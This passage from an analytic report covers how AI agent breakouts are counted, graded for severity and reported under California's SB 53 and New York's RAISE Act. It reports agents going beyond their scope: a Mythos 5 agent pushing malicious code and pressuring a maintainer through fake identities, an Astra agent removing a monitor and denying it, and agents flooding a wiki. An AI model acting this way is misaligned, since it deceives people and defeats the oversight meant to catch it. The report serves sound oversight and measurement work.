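Planting known breakouts among the transcripts is much more practical. If the auditors added 100 disguised examples and the search found 95, its estimated recall would be 95%, with a Wilson interval of about 89–98%. The estimate would apply only to breakouts like the planted ones, so the examples should cover different kinds of boundary and include some agents that explain their actions persuasively.

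AISI had a much smaller set of records and could combine automated scanning with expert reading. The 19 out-of-scope actions occurred in 8.2% of its runs (10 of 122), but that average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
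| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

Even these intervals are probably too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going outside its scope.

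### What severity scales measure

Breakouts have no common grading scale, and existing scales measure different things. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents that separates incidents from hazards. Its entry *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) bases the distinction on whether harm has occurred. If harm is plausible but hasn't happened, the event is a hazard.

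OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. It combines the standard severity score for software flaws with ratings of features that can make a flaw worse in an agent, such as autonomy and tool use. Because the system grades weaknesses rather than events, the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests would get the same score whether or not a model had used it. The score is useful for deciding what to fix first but not for comparing two breakouts.

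METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, scores the agent's behavior in each incident for overreach, meaning how far it knowingly went beyond its scope, and for deception. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers run from staying within the task's limits, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. Seven of the 44 incidents came from Opus 4.7's own system card, so people should check at least those grades.

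OpenAI's internal scale determines how fast people respond. Only the highest grade, P0, pages the security team immediately, and neither October case received it. An initial grade that is too low can therefore lengthen the time to contain a breakout.

Which incident looks worst can depend on whether the grader looks at damage or at the model's behaviour. In July, Anthropic judged by damage and said that the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact, because the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September, it judged by behaviour and was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had acted more recklessly and ignored stronger evidence that its surroundings were real.

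### Two incidents, graded

Two cases show where careful raters could disagree. In the most serious part of AISI's incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The other case is the Astra agent that removed a monitor and denied it. These illustrative grades apply the OECD's and METR's questions:

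| Question | AISI's Mythos 5 agent | OpenAI's Astra agent |
|---|---|---|
| Did harm occur? | No, unless deceiving the maintainer counts as harm | No known harm |
| How far did it overreach? | Very far if it knew that the people were real, less far if it believed they were simulated | Far enough to subvert routine monitoring, if it understood what the monitor was for |
| How much did it deceive? | A great deal if deceiving outsiders counts, less if only hiding from AISI counts | It gave a false answer to a direct question, but the code change would show the truth |

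A rater who cares most about potential harm to outsiders would rank the AISI case first. One who cares most about losing oversight might choose the Astra case, since no agent in METR's catalogue had taken effective steps to disable a monitor.

Much of the disagreement concerns what the agents knew. AISI can't say when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether its agents misunderstood the purpose of monitoring or tended to evade it, and plans experiments to find out. Raters should therefore grade the observable facts first, such as who was affected and which controls stopped working, and record any judgement about what the agent knew separately. Two people should grade each incident independently, and the report should include both grades if they differ.

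### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both deadlines depend on when someone decides that an incident has occurred, as does any measure of time to detect.

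The RAISE Act didn't apply in summer 2026, but OpenAI's dates show how much the starting point matters. If the incident had been reportable and the clock had started on each of these dates, the deadlines would have been:

| Start of the clock | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Late-May sighting (taken as 26 May) | 29 May | 10 June |
| Alert on 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Security incident on 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
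| Link with Hugging Face on 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

A report due within 72 hours of 5 July would have reached the state three days before the break-in at Hugging Face, while one due within 15 days could have arrived a week after the break-in ended. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, the day after it made the connection.

Many breakouts won't be reportable. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Astra case resembles the first part of that description, but whether it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement. An operator that wants to learn from its own breakouts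 needs a much lower threshold than the law's.

A short deadline also means reporting before the facts are clear. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, though narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Anthropic's July account, for example, warned the public promptly, but the longer investigation did not support its explanation of the models' behaviour. An early report should separate confirmed events from explanations, and the operator should update both.

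### Why disclosed incidents are not a rate

The number of breakouts that a company discloses depends on at least four things:

*disclosed breakouts ≈ runs × breakout rate × share detected × share disclosed*

Suppose two companies make the same number of runs. One has 40 breakouts, detects half and discloses everything it finds, so the public hears about 20. The other has 200, detects a fifth and discloses a tenth of those, so the public hears about four. Judging by public reports, the second company appears to have a fifth as many breakouts as the first, when it actually has five times as many.

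METR's catalogue has this problem, according to its own notes. Of its 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts reflect how much each company had published more than how often its agents misbehave. Another 18 come from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting examples from a larger number of cheating attempts. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or didn't report much more severe incidents.

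Outsiders sometimes find incidents that a company hasn't disclosed. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour. If it follows them, its count of disclosed incidents will probably rise even if its agents improve.

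OpenAI's and AISI's agents ran without some of the safeguards in commercial products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. So dividing the number of breakouts in such tests by the number of customers' runs wouldn't give the breakout rate for ordinary use.

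To turn a count of breakouts into a rate, a company would have to publish how many runs it searched, what kinds of work they covered, what share of breakouts it estimates the search caught, and how severe an incident must be for the company to disclose it. Anthropic came closest in its second audit, for which it searched 481 million transcripts and stated a threshold of similar or worse severity. But dividing its seven known runs by 481 million wouldn't give a reliable rate, because most of those transcripts came from work that may never have given the model a chance to reach a real system.
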